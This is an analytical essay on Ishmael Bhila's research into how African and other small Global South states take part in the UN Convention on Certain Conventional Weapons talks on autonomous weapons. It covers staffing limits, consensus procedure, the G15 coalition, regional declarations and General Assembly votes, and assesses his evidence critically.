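# Ishmael Bhila on African and Global South States in the Autonomous Weapons Talks

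## Who Ishmael Bhila is and how he studies the talks

Ishmael Bhila is a Zimbabwean researcher at Paderborn University in Germany. He studies how small states, many of them African, take part in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. He wants to know what keeps such states out and how a few have gained influence anyway. He also argues that the talks neglect algorithmic bias, which is systematic error in a computer system that affects some groups of people more than others.

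### The weapons and the talks

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, uses sensor data to select and attack targets without further human action. A drone qualifies if a soldier launches it over an area and it then attacks whatever matches a stored profile, but not if a pilot picks each target on a screen, however advanced the drone is. Human Rights Watch, in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), likewise distinguishes these weapons by whether sensor processing, rather than human input, determines the target. In *Strained missions*, his main paper on small-state diplomacy, Bhila (2024) adopts a very similar definition from a proposal by the State of Palestine, but then loosens it by counting decision-making software and automated systems with a human operator as part of the problem too. Some of his examples of the danger, such as Israel's use of AI in Gaza, therefore need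 not involve a weapon that picks its own targets.

States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. One protocol bans blinding lasers. In a 2023 interview with the Research Society of International Law (RSIL) in Pakistan, Bhila presented that ban as the example to follow, because states acted before the weapon became a problem. States began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. Since 2017 they have done so in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which consists mainly of state delegations despite its name and usually meets in Geneva for a week at a time.

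The GGE works by consensus, so a report goes through only if no state objects. In the UN General Assembly states vote, and a majority can pass a resolution over the objections of the strongest military powers, though a resolution does not by itself oblige anyone to give up a weapon. Bhila criticizes exclusion but still sees advantages in consensus. Voting is easy for a small state, he argues, but it also lets the state vote on texts to which it has contributed nothing. Consensus forces delegations to understand the subject, and he thinks the resulting norms are more effective. It also strains missions with few staff, and he concedes that Russia and the United States can block a report without political consequences. That concession is hard to reconcile with his claim about effectiveness. If any one state can block the outcome, even good discussion may never lead to law, and when his paper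 appeared in 2024, seven years of GGE meetings had not led to a treaty.

Most UN states have called for a legally binding instrument (a treaty or new CCW protocol that obliges the states that join it). The states Bhila calls highly militarised, which have large armed forces and weapons programmes and include the United States and Russia, reply that international humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. That law, which limits how wars are fought, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, hold back when the expected civilian harm would be excessive for the military gain, and take precautions, whatever weapon they use.

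A new instrument would add rules about the weapon itself. Owuamanam (2026), in *The machines must not choose who dies*, wants one that prohibits autonomous weapons designed to target people and strictly limits the rest. If a machine could tell soldiers from civilians as well as any human and also met the other two duties, existing law would give little ground for objecting to it. On Bhila's account, the G15, a cross-regional group of 15 states that drafts joint proposals in the GGE, would still object, because its members value human control over force in itself, whether or not it makes targeting more accurate.

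UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to conclude such an instrument by 2026, Ighobor reported in *Unregulated Autonomous Weapons Systems Pose Risk to Africa* (2024). In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026), Transformer called 2026 an inflection point because states had to decide at the end of the year whether to continue the present effort, a question put to the CCW's Review Conference in November.

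### Researcher and campaigner

Bhila came to weapons law from sociology and development work. The University of Siegen lists a sociology degree from Great Zimbabwe University, a master's in international relations from Midlands State University, also in Zimbabwe, and jobs as a project coordinator in Zimbabwe, Uganda and Hong Kong. In mid-2023, when RSIL interviewed him, he was a doctoral researcher in international law at the University of Portsmouth. He has since continued the doctorate at Paderborn under Jutta Weber, a professor of media sociology. (In a machine-translated notice of November 2024 Paderborn University put the start of the doctorate at Paderborn, which the earlier interview contradicts.)

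Weber heads Meaningful Human Control, a network of German universities that studies AI in warfare and has received about €2.25 million from the federal research ministry since its launch in April 2022. It is named after the phrase many states and campaigners use for what they want the law to protect. The network awards fellowships to researchers from the Global South, the usual name for the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East outside the rich West. Bhila was one of four fellows who came to Paderborn for a working meeting in May 2024. He stayed, and has been a research associate at Paderborn University since October 2024, according to the university. He also held a fellowship in 2024 and 2025 at Siegen's research centre "Media of Cooperation", which funded *Strained missions*.

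Bhila also founded Virtual Planet Africa, which aims to involve young Africans in politics, development and international law, and has been its director since 2017. The organisation belongs to Stop Killer Robots, the international campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, and concentrates on getting African states to participate fully in the talks. Bhila has also written submissions to the bodies he studies. He wrote one to the UN Human Rights Council in 2023, and in 2024 he and two co-authors wrote another for the Secretary-General's report on autonomous weapons.

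So Bhila both observes the talks and campaigns for a particular result. He does not hide this, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes both roles on its contributor page, *Ishmael Bhila*. In *Strained missions*, though, he declared no conflict of interest and acknowledged the Siegen funding without mentioning the campaign. Such declarations usually concern financial interests, so the omission is not a serious lapse, but readers who know him only from that journal would not learn that he is a campaigner.

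This should count against some of his claims more than others. Anyone can check his attendance figures and his reports of public statements against UN lists and recordings. His judgements of motive and success deserve more caution, such as his conclusion that the G15 "can no longer be ignored". Although he is a member of Stop Killer Robots, he does not seem to simply repeat a campaign line. He told RSIL that civil society had so far largely failed to stigmatise these weapons, and that "completely banning them is now an exercise in futility".

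He writes more cautiously than he speaks, so the paper is the safer guide where it differs from the interview. In the interview he treated it as settled that an autonomous weapons system was first used in Libya. Only later in the conversation, he attributed the claim that the drone, a Turkish Kargu-2, had fully autonomous functions to a report by UN experts. In *Strained missions* he wrote that the first recorded use "is believed" to have been in Libya in 2020.

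Bhila also wrote an article for the ICRC's blog with Ingvild Bode, who leads the AutoNorms project at the University of Southern Denmark. His link to the project, which the European Research Council funds, consists of that one article. Ruigrok (2026), in *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, explains that AutoNorms investigates how everyday practices make norms, whereas most scholars start from treaties and diplomatic declarations. In their article, *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems*, Bode and Bhila (2024) examined software that advises commanders on the use of force and traced how bias can enter at each stage, from the choice of data to the review after use. Bhila was supported by Siegen money, while AutoNorms funded Bode. Neither his Siegen CV nor his Paderborn staff page lists a post at AutoNorms, and in 2023 he spoke of Bode and her colleague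 Anna Nadibaidze as scholars whose work he was citing.

The connection between Bhila's and Bode's ideas predates the joint article. In *Norm-making and the Global South*, Bode (2019) observed that a growing number of Global South states were active in the CCW talks and backed a preventive ban on fully autonomous systems, which was unusual for a UN disarmament forum. Bhila starts with the states that are missing or silent, then asks how the active ones manage to take part.

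### How he observes and interprets the talks

His main method is event ethnography, in which he watches meetings and records who attends, who speaks, for how long, and what happens around the formal debate. For *Strained missions* he took field notes on GGE sessions, some in the room and some online, checked them against the public recordings, and combined them with ten interviews with diplomats. In separate work on algorithmic bias, he read 73 working papers and other submissions by participants.

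The method works well for learning things that no official document contains. During one session, Bhila asked a diplomat from a small state for a view of the discussion. The diplomat replied that the delegation had its own thoughts but "we are waiting to see what our partners think about the issue". Bhila took this to mean that the state could not settle its position until China and Russia had said whether they supported a binding instrument. He may well be right, and he knew which delegation he was talking to. But he keeps his sources anonymous, so readers have to take both the quotation and his interpretation on trust.

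Timing also limits what Bhila could observe. He lists 15 GGE sessions between November 2017 and March 2024, but he began observing in 2022, so he can have followed at most five as they happened. He depends on recordings for the earlier ten, and these capture the speeches but not the informal conversations in the corridors. His account of how alliances formed in 2020 and 2021 therefore rests on what participants later told him and on the documents they left.

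He reads all this material through postcolonial theory, which holds that institutions and habits of thought from the colonial period still shape who has power and whose knowledge counts. He used the approach before he wrote about weapons. His first listed article, written with Edson Chiwenga in 2023, was about street vendors in Harare and the policies that confine them. In studying the GGE, he uses it to examine procedure and expertise. Where a realist scholar of international relations might explain a small delegation's silence only by its lack of power, Bhila also asks how the forum came to reward the resources that former colonial powers have in abundance. He treats diplomats from small states as people who make strategy and law, but he admits that conflicts within the Global South undermine the moral arguments its diplomats make for disarmament.

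The weak point in Bhila's method is the lack of comparison, since all ten of his interviewees represented states in Africa, Asia, the Middle East or Latin America. If a diplomat from a small European state also covers several subjects alone, staff numbers explain a good part of what Bhila attributes to colonial history, and he cannot separate the two with these interviews.

His publications since then continue in the same direction. In *Investigating the kill cloud*, Bhila (2025) reported on a Berlin conference about networked warfare that Weber had helped organise. In *Decentring the governance of AI in the military*, Bhila (2026) wrote about what he calls the "postcolonial subject", whom other writers tend to portray as a victim or leave out. He argues that such people also produce knowledge and shape the norms for military AI.

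### What counts as a small state

Bhila says that area and population are "not very useful" for analysing who makes disarmament law. He defines smallness by power relative to others, and in *Strained missions* he gives six criteria for the states he has in mind:

1. The state is less militarised than its Western counterparts.
2. No regional military alliance such as NATO protects it.
3. Its economy is vulnerable.
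4. The international system has historically marginalised it.
5. It has limited capability to influence foreign policy.
6. Its internal politics are fragile.

A state need not meet all six, but every state he includes meets at least three.

The idea behind this is sensible, since a country of 40 million people with one overworked disarmament diplomat faces much the same difficulty in Geneva as a country of four million with one. But the threshold is very loose. One state could qualify on the first three criteria and another on the last three, so both would count as "small" with no listed feature in common. The criteria also overlap with what he sets out to show. If historical marginalisation helps to make a state small, it is unsurprising to find that small states are marginal.

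His own examples raise further problems with the definition. The ten states in his interview sample include one in Asia with up to 45 million people, which his criteria permit. He describes most of the sample by population, although he has just said that population is of little use. Pakistan is a harder case. Bhila names its diplomats, with those of Panama, Sierra Leone, the Philippines and others, among the "brilliant diplomats from small states" who have made a reputation in the talks. Pakistan has more than 200 million people and nuclear weapons, and the same paper expressly counts nuclear powers among the big powers it contrasts with small states. Yet Pakistan can meet his criteria, since it belongs to no alliance like NATO, has a vulnerable economy and was a British colony. India, which is clearly not a small state, also meets the second and fourth criteria and arguably the third.

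Pakistan has called for a ban on autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and India has resisted new law. Bhila may sometimes use "small" to mean "wants a treaty", though not always, because he also counts as small the states that wait for Russia and China or regard the whole subject as far-fetched. For his argument about capacity, he could have used a simpler criterion from his own data, since each of the ten states in the sample had exactly one diplomat in Geneva dealing with disarmament.

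### His objection to "Global South"

The looseness of "small" matters because Bhila distrusts the obvious alternative, "Global South". RSIL asked him in 2023 whether the division between Global North and Global South fitted these weapons at all. He answered that "Global South" groups Russia, China and India with states that want regulation, although those three in effect side with the United States and Britain in keeping regulation to a minimum. He said this made the concept "almost useless" for analysing who takes part in the talks and how they differ. He liked "Third World" even less, calling it colonial, and said that if he had to generalise he would speak of non-Western approaches to international law.

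Russia is an odd inclusion, since most writers do not place it in the Global South. Bhila has support on China and India. *The Global South and Autonomous Weapons Controls*, published by the VCDNP, a disarmament centre in Vienna, summarised work by Alexander Hoppenbrouwers, a former intern there. Hoppenbrouwers found that small Global South states tend to argue for a strict binding instrument, while large ones such as China and India take a different course. China, Russia, Israel and the United States later refused to sign a joint declaration at a summit on military AI in Spain, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published in 2026 by the Canadian think tank CIGI. The declaration dealt with military AI in general, so it is only indirect evidence about a treaty on autonomous weapons, but military strength predicts the refusals better than geography does.

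Bhila went on using the term "Global South". It is in the subtitle of *Strained missions*, and his Paderborn staff page lists "Global South perspectives" as a research focus. He told RSIL that he objected to how people use the term, not to its existence, so his continued use of it is not much of a contradiction. Since then he has usually used the phrase "small states from the Global South", evidently to exclude China and India, though how well it does so depends on how he defines "small".

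## Why African and other small states are often absent or silent

Bhila bases his explanation mainly on the ten interviews for *Strained missions*. He held them between May and December 2023 with diplomats from four African states, three Asian, two Latin American and one Middle Eastern. He coded the answers by theme, together with his notes on the GGE sessions. The African states have at most 15 million people each, and one was in conflict. All the interviewees worked at missions in Geneva, so he did not interview diplomats from the small states that have no mission there.

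### Membership and attendance

A state must first be a party to the CCW to take part in its decisions. In 2023 Bhila told RSIL that the convention had 126 parties, plus four states that signed in the early 1980s but never ratified it. He said 26 of these 130 states were African, less than half of the continent's countries.

That total is too low. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' official list, *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, updated in March 2025, includes 26 African parties and three African signatories (Egypt, Nigeria and Sudan), which makes 29 of Africa's 54 states. Only two states joined between the interview and that update, and one was Singapore, so Bhila's figure was at least two short in 2023 as well. He probably counted the parties and left out the signatories. If only parties count, he is right that the African total is less than half.

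Bhila's figures for states outside the convention also differ. In his work on algorithmic bias, he wrote that 65 UN members were not parties, while in *Strained missions* he counted 63 "Global South states". The two new members probably explain the difference, since UNODA lists 63 UN members as neither parties nor signatories. But those 63 include Andorra and San Marino, so they are not all in the Global South, and Bhila is wrong that Andorra is the only Western state outside the convention. According to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), the convention still had 128 parties in November 2026.

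Any state may still join the CCW, so Bhila's word "exclusionary" is too strong for membership itself. The convention is more than thirty years older than the talks on autonomous weapons, so a state's absence from it is little evidence of its view of these weapons. Non-parties can attend, as Angola did in 2023, but only as observers, whose position is weak. On the last day of the May 2023 session, the meeting ejected observer states, international organisations and civil society at Russia's insistence, according to *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023) by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law.

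Many African parties either do not attend the talks or attend without speaking. Bhila told RSIL that only 17 African states had contributed to the GGE even once since 2017. At the May 2023 session he saw five: Algeria, Cameroon, Nigeria, Sierra Leone and South Africa. Only Algeria and South Africa spoke, both very briefly.

UN records list more African states than Bhila does. The final report on the March and May sessions, the UN's *Rapport du Groupe d’experts gouvernementaux sur les technologies émergentes* (2023), lists 12 African parties, plus Egypt as a signatory and Angola as an observer. A draft from before the May session, the UN's *Report of the 2023 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2023), includes eight of the 12. The other four, Burundi, Malawi, Morocco and Togo, probably registered for May. Bhila mentions none of these four. The final list also omits Cameroon and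 Nigeria, although Bhila saw them.

Registered delegates may never enter the room, and an observer may overlook people who do, so Bhila's figure of five is not a reliable count of who attended. His figure of two speakers is more reliable because the formal debate is on public recordings, but it leaves out anything said in closed consultations. It also understates participation because a statement from the African Group may cover states that do not speak themselves.

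### From the mission to the capital

A state that is a party to the CCW still needs staff to attend its meetings. Bhila gives the example of Zimbabwe, whose Geneva mission had 12 people to cover disarmament, human rights, the environment and all other subjects, on which he counts about 560 UN treaties. Zimbabwe is not a party to the CCW, so the example is an awkward one. He said some African delegations could send only interns to the GGE. He also cited research by Article 36, which found that poorer states are less likely to be able to afford to attend disarmament meetings.

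All ten interviewees brought up the size of their missions. To participate fully in a GGE session, a diplomat has to read earlier reports, study other states' proposals, prepare statements and respond to changes. One diplomat recalled that a delegate of "one of the producer countries" asked which paragraph of the report the diplomat was covering. The delegate assumed that every state divided the report among several experts, as the large delegations did, but the diplomat had to read all of it alone. Diplomats also rotate between posts, so someone who has mastered the subject may soon leave, and the successor has to start again.

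Staff numbers only partly explain why states are absent or silent, though. The two Latin American states in Bhila's sample had one disarmament diplomat each, but had been involved in the discussions since 2013. Some African delegations are also larger than others. According to the UN's *List of participants* (2019), Algeria sent at least seven people to that year's meetings, including officials from the defence ministry, the national police and the higher education ministry.

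Diplomats from the United States, China, Britain and France can base their positions on national AI policies or defence directives. According to Bhila, most small states have nothing comparable, so their diplomats decide based on what seems useful at the time. Costa Rica and Panama are exceptions because they have no armies and depend on international law for their security, which gave them a reason to favour strict rules before anyone wrote an AI policy.

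Without a policy, the diplomat has to ask the capital for instructions. That usually means learning the subject first, then persuading a ministry that it deserves attention. Meanwhile, the text under negotiation keeps changing, and the debate may have moved on by the time an answer arrives. Speaking without permission is also risky. Bhila tells of an African diplomat in New York who raised gender inequality in disarmament and then received a call from the capital, with a strong warning about introducing ideas that nobody there had discussed.

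Capitals often have little technical advice to give. "We don't have the luxury of having with us eight experts," one interviewee said, adding that many capitals were 12 or 14 hours away by plane and could not send even one. The CCW has a sponsorship programme to widen participation, but it can't help a state that has no expert to send. Bhila points out that Britain works closely with its universities on its positions, whereas small states lose many of their specialists to emigration.

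Language also makes it harder for some African states to take part. Bhila complained to RSIL that the report under discussion in May 2023 was available only in English, although by his count 29 African states are French-speaking. The French version of the final report is dated 30 January and 1 February 2024, more than eight months after states adopted the report.

Some governments also depend on a powerful partner for their security, so they wait for it to take a position, as the delegation watching Russia and China did. In some interviews, Bhila heard that small developing states had refrained from raising issues in the weapons talks in return for support on trade and development. He names no case, so readers can't judge how common this is. Where this happens, the state has the knowledge and staff to speak but decides that the support matters more.

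### Drafting that runs into the night

The last obstacle comes on the final day, when delegations settle the wording of the report. Bhila told RSIL that highly militarised states often make the talks run late so that dissenting diplomats from small states will leave. The United States can bring in a fresh team, but a lone diplomat has no replacement. Once that diplomat leaves, nobody is there to defend the passages the state cared about, such as those on bias in May 2023.

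This is an accusation of deliberate tactics, and he supports it only with the phrase "My research showed". He did not repeat it in *Strained missions* the following year.

Other witnesses confirm the late hours. Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* (2023) reports that the formal meeting ended at 6pm on Thursday, after which the chair, Ambassador Flávio Damico of Brazil, invited a select group of states to work on the report informally. These talks continued through Friday, and states adopted the text at about 1am on Saturday. Acheson (2023), in *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox*, also reported negotiations late on Friday night, and accused Russia and the United States of using different tactics to stall and give their arms industries time. But neither account mentions small delegations going home, or anyone prolonging the session to make them leave. If the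 campaign's account is right, some states were already excluded on Thursday evening because the chair had not invited them.

It is also unclear whether Bhila could have seen what he describes. The informal talks were not recorded or live-streamed, and on the Friday evening the chair sent civil society out after Russia objected to its presence. The UN report lists Bhila's organisation, Virtual Planet Africa, among the NGOs at the session, so he was presumably sent out too. Diplomats may have told him afterwards who stayed, but he does not say that he relied on their accounts.

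Another, more ordinary explanation is that talks that need consensus tend to run late, because no delegation wants to give up its last objection before the deadline.

The late hours probably help the militarised states, whether or not those states plan them. Article 36 argued that a session without any agreement would have made states more likely to take the subject to another forum, so Russia, the United States and others had reason to accept a weak report. Any party can block such a report, but only if its diplomat is still in the room. Evening work continued in the March 2026 session, when the GGE held informal consultations without civil society on two evenings (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*).

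### Exclusion or low priority

Some of Bhila's interviewees said their governments stay away from the talks because they have more urgent problems. The phrase "bread and butter" came up in three of the ten interviews, and Bhila relates it to problems such as debt, terrorism and underdevelopment. One diplomat said that when their country dealt with disarmament at all, it concentrated on nuclear weapons. Another mentioned Barbados, which is influential in climate negotiations and leaves other subjects alone.

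Bhila says small states have too few staff to cover every subject and must choose, whereas large ones can send experts to everything. This is true, but it does not explain why a government would choose to skip the talks on autonomous weapons. He told RSIL that South Africa, Nigeria and Egypt, the African states he thought might be moving towards such weapons, had participated fully since 2013. Most of the others, he said, had no plans to develop them and so regarded them as almost a non-issue. By his own account, then, attendance depends a good deal on interest in the weapons. If a government stays away because it does not care about the subject, its absence is poor evidence that anyone shut it out.

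ORF, an Indian think tank, argued in 2019 that outsiders too readily assume autonomous weapons are a low priority in Africa. It pointed out that Algeria, Egypt, Ghana, Uganda and Zimbabwe were among the first states to support a ban. Ghana and Zimbabwe are not parties to the CCW, so membership doesn't reliably show whether a government has a view.

More African states have since taken a public position. Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* reports that in November 2025 Angola, Mozambique and Nigeria joined a statement that the draft text in the GGE was a sufficient basis for negotiations. By then, 46 states supported the statement. None of the three African states is a full party to the CCW. According to Varella, a group of African states joined the call for negotiations in March 2026, which helped bring the number of supporters above 70.

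These signatures are evidence that African governments are not simply indifferent, but they do not prove that the subject is a high priority, because signing a joint statement takes far less work than a week of drafting. Most likely, many of these governments would like a treaty, but not enough to take a diplomat off other work. Lack of staff is therefore a real barrier, but a government can overcome it if it cares enough.

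### The warning from Libya

Bhila thinks governments that put the subject off are making a mistake, because the weapons may be used in Africa. His main example is Libya in 2020.

The claim comes from a March 2021 report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the arms embargo. The panel described how forces of the UN-recognised government in Tripoli pursued retreating convoys of the rival commander Khalifa Haftar with drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving at a target. It named the Turkish Kargu-2, a small rotor drone that carries an explosive charge, as one of these weapons. It called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapons system and wrote that such systems were programmed to attack without a data connection to the operator.

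The dispute is about what the drones did. The panel described what they had been programmed to do, but did not establish that a Kargu-2 had selected a target by itself in that fighting, or that such an attack had killed anyone. STM, the manufacturer, later said the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. The think tank ISS Africa, in *Is Africa the next frontier for autonomous weapons?*, says only that the first real test of a fully autonomous weapon "allegedly" took place in Libya.

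Bhila also told RSIL that the weapon had been used "against Libya", which is misleading. The panel reported that one side in a Libyan civil war used an imported weapon on the other. This is better evidence that such weapons will spread to African conflicts than that foreign powers will use them on Africans.

Apart from this case, he argues that armed groups will be able to make such weapons by adding AI to drones they already have. ISS Africa's *Is Africa ready for weapons that call their own shots?* uses the history of small arms on the continent to suggest that autonomous weapons bought by governments would probably end up with armed groups too. Lansana Gberie, Sierra Leone's ambassador in Geneva, told Ighobor in 2024 that a new arms race could take resources away from peacebuilding and development. If Gberie is right, even a government worried about basic economic needs has a reason to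 care about these weapons. But it may have only one disarmament diplomat in Geneva, who would have to miss another meeting to attend the GGE.

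## How small states gain influence through coalitions, regional declarations and votes

Bhila thinks small states have gained influence in the GGE by sharing the work, because a diplomat working alone on disarmament cannot study every proposal. In his view, small groups of specialists have changed the debate. He has little faith in the large political groups these states already belong to, such as the African Group and the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM), which grew out of many newly independent states' refusal to take sides in the Cold War. He thinks these groups offer solidarity but little help with drafting.

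### Why the large groups produce little text

Bhila accepts that non-alignment once let small states use competition between the great powers to their advantage. But on weapons law, he now calls the groups "mere ideological spaces where political solidarity is pledged".

Bhila's evidence comes from the interviews. Whichever state holds the chair writes the group's statement, and according to one diplomat it usually takes the previous text and changes a few things. The groups are also too big to agree on much. India and Pakistan both belong to NAM but want opposite things from the talks. A diplomat from another NAM state said that negotiators need to know what worries other delegations and where they want the talks to go, and that the big groups don't help much with that.

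### The G15

In 2020 Costa Rica, Panama and the Philippines began submitting joint papers and taking common positions in the debates. El Salvador, Peru and Uruguay joined them, followed by Argentina, Ecuador, Palestine and Sierra Leone. These ten states submitted a joint working paper in 2021. By 2024, Bhila writes, Colombia, the Dominican Republic, Guatemala, Kazakhstan and Nigeria had also joined, bringing the number to 15.

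The G15 is a looser group than its name suggests. Bhila's reference list includes a March 2022 proposal with ten sponsors, the same number as in 2021, but Guatemala, Kazakhstan and Nigeria had replaced Ecuador, El Salvador and Peru. The group is also less cross-regional than it sounds, since ten of the 15 states are Latin American or Caribbean. Few African governments have used this route. Only Sierra Leone and Nigeria belong to the group, and Nigeria has signed the CCW without ratifying it, so it can co-sponsor papers but has no part in the decision.

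Bhila attributes the group's success to its diplomats' knowledge of the subject and their support for each other in meetings. One interviewee cited Palestine's delegation, which consisted of one woman. The interviewee said she submitted a thoughtful working paper and argued so well that the United States debated with her and met her informally. This is a fellow diplomat's impression, not an American's, but it suggests that a skilled diplomat can get a hearing even without a larger delegation.

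The group argues mainly for human control over weapons. Bhila writes that before it joined the debate, delegations mostly discussed whether international humanitarian law applied to these weapons. In their 2021 paper, the ten states set out elements of a wider framework that also drew on human rights law and international criminal law. They wanted weapons law to include "meaningful human control", a phrase Article 36 had introduced in 2013. They treated human control as valuable in itself, however accurate the weapon.

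This argument has a great advantage over complaints about accuracy, because better sensors cannot refute it. But a government that doesn't share the underlying value has little reason to accept it. Opponents can also reply that a purely ethical objection belongs in another forum, since Bhila himself says that states created the CCW to implement humanitarian law.

ASIL's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law*, by the Canadian law professor Benjamin Perrin, offers an argument that might spare the G15 from choosing between ethics and existing law. Perrin writes that one can argue that handing life-and-death decisions to machines violates the Martens Clause, an existing part of humanitarian law that appeals to humanity and the public conscience where no specific rule applies. The militarised states could reply that, if so, no new treaty is needed.

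### Did Draft Protocol VI change what the major powers did?

The CCW has five protocols on particular weapons. Members of the group proposed a sixth in Argentina and other states' *Draft Protocol VI* (2022). A draft protocol is harder to ignore than a paper of general views because it gives other delegations wording to accept, amend or reject.

Bhila claims that it "obliged the big powers" to present their own ideas as draft articles instead of "mere thought papers". His evidence is one interview with a diplomat on 25 September 2023. The diplomat called the draft articles "the American way of extending their hand" and also saw "a more ethical flavour" in the GGE's reports.

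The timing is consistent with the G15 having influenced the United States and several allies, which submitted a paper on principles and good practices in March 2022 and draft articles a year later, after the G15's text had appeared. But both sides may have been following the same instruction. The agenda item for 2022, printed at the top of Draft Protocol VI, already told states to consider possible measures, "taking into account the example of existing protocols within the Convention". The American text also kept to humanitarian law, which had been the United States' position all along.

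The plural "big powers" goes beyond the evidence, because the interviewee spoke only of the Americans. Bhila also interviewed nobody from the United States who could confirm the motive. The G15 probably helped change the form of the American proposal, but there is much less reason to think it changed what the United States wanted.

Bhila's case is stronger for the states in between. Around 2021, by his account, Brazil, Chile and Mexico favoured something closer to voluntary guidelines, and the same interviewee wondered whether they had an interest in defensive autonomous weapons of their own. By September 2025 Brazil was speaking for 42 states that wanted negotiations, and in 2026 it joined Mexico, Panama and four other states in formally proposing them. Panama is a founding member of the G15, so Brazil and Mexico had moved towards the group's position. It is unclear whether the group persuaded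 them, since Perrin also links the growing support for a treaty to the use of such weapons in Ukraine and Gaza.

### The Freetown Communiqué

Bhila's account of the G15 is dated January 2024. On 17 and 18 April that year, representatives of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) met in Freetown, the capital of Sierra Leone. Their meeting offers a test of his scepticism about regional groups.

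In the *Communiqué of the Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspects* (2024), ECOWAS states committed themselves to support the urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, with specific prohibitions and regulations. They wrote that poor regulation of the arms trade had already worsened conflict and terrorism in West Africa, and that autonomous weapons might become easy to copy and sell to criminal networks and armed groups. They also feared that an arms race would undermine their efforts to build peace through economic and political integration.

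This was only partly a West African position, and it was not a common African one. ECOWAS had 15 members at the time, and three of them (Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger) had announced in January that they were leaving. The representatives agreed that they wanted a treaty, but on everything else they endorsed only "the process of working towards the emergence of a common regional position". They did not define the weapons, specify which ones to ban or choose a forum for the negotiations.

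Bhila is right that a regional group produced support for a treaty without producing treaty text, but he underrates that support. According to the ECOWAS representatives, the African Group told the GGE in 2021 that it wanted a binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control. The ten-state coalition submitted its working paper in the same year. The African Group therefore made the main demand about as early as the coalition's specialists did, and it represented many more governments.

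The two kinds of group also overlap more than his contrast suggests. Sierra Leone, which hosted the Freetown meeting, and Costa Rica, which hosted a Latin American and Caribbean conference in Belén in 2023, both belong to the G15. The ECOWAS representatives took note of the Belén communiqué and a declaration by the Caribbean Community (CARICOM). A specialist coalition can write the text, and a regional meeting can then win over governments that have nobody to send to Geneva.

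### Votes in the General Assembly

Small states can also use their numbers by voting. Bhila thinks voting takes little effort for them but has little substance, a view that comes from a single interview. He adds that expertise counts for more in the CCW, while in a voting forum it matters more which powerful state a country is aligned with.

The General Assembly's pace supports Bhila's point about substance. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted 72 disarmament texts in two meetings on one day, with nearly 200 recorded votes, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. A mission with one disarmament diplomat could not have studied all of them.

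The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. The table gives the final votes of the first three years.

| Date | For | Against | Abstained | African states against | African states abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Mali | Madagascar, Niger, South Sudan |
| 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | None | None |
| 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Burundi | None |

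Human Rights Watch (2024) listed the states that voted against or abstained in 2023, and the University of Padua Human Rights Centre, in *United Nations*, named the 15 that abstained in 2024. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the names for 2025. In 2026, 163 states supported the resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

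African opposition has thus been rare and has not lasted. Niger voted against the first resolution in committee, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, but abstained in the final vote. Mali's military government relied on Russian fighters at the time, which fits Bhila's point about alignment, although the vote alone does not reveal the reason. The four states named for 2023 did not necessarily change their minds later, because the totals for, against and abstaining leave out states that do not vote. In December 2023, 26 states did not vote, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023).

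The resolutions win such large majorities partly because they demand so little. In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views. In 2024 it arranged informal talks in New York. Stop Killer Robots welcomed these talks as the first to include all states in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). In 2025 the Assembly only encouraged further exchanges and called on the CCW's parties to finish their text "with a view to future negotiations". The campaign called that resolution "a modest approach" in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

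Even so, the United States voted against it, after neither opposing nor abstaining on the two earlier ones. The draft articles of 2023 may have been a gesture of cooperation, but the United States had since pulled back.

The 2025 vote also divided the G15. Nine of its members were among the 30 states that co-sponsored Austria's text in committee, but Argentina, a member since 2021, abstained in the final vote. Small groups too evidently have trouble holding a common position. Only two of the 30 co-sponsors, Cabo Verde and Sierra Leone, were African.

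### The case for another forum

Bhila calls the CCW exclusionary, yet he prefers its consensus process to a vote. These views are compatible because a forum can serve its participants well and still keep other states out. But the benefit he sees in consensus then goes mainly to states that already have the staff to follow the talks. Governments without a disarmament specialist have one more reason to stay away from a forum that takes so much work to follow.

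The legal scholar Thompson Chengeta has argued for another forum. Bhila cites Chengeta's 2022 essay on whether the CCW is the right framework when raising the problem of inclusion and exclusion. One strong argument for the General Assembly is that all 54 African states belong to it, whether or not they are parties to the CCW. The Assembly can also set up negotiations by majority vote, so no single state can block them.

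However, states do not always attend talks that are open to them. Stop Killer Robots counted 96 states at the New York talks in May 2025, about half the UN's members and fewer than the CCW has parties. Moving the talks to New York would remove the membership barrier and the veto, but governments would still have to find someone to send.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Meanwhile, the GGE was working on its own text. In 2023 the CCW's parties told it to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Dutch chair used a "rolling text", a draft revised from session to session. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), Brazil declared on behalf of 42 states in September 2025 that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

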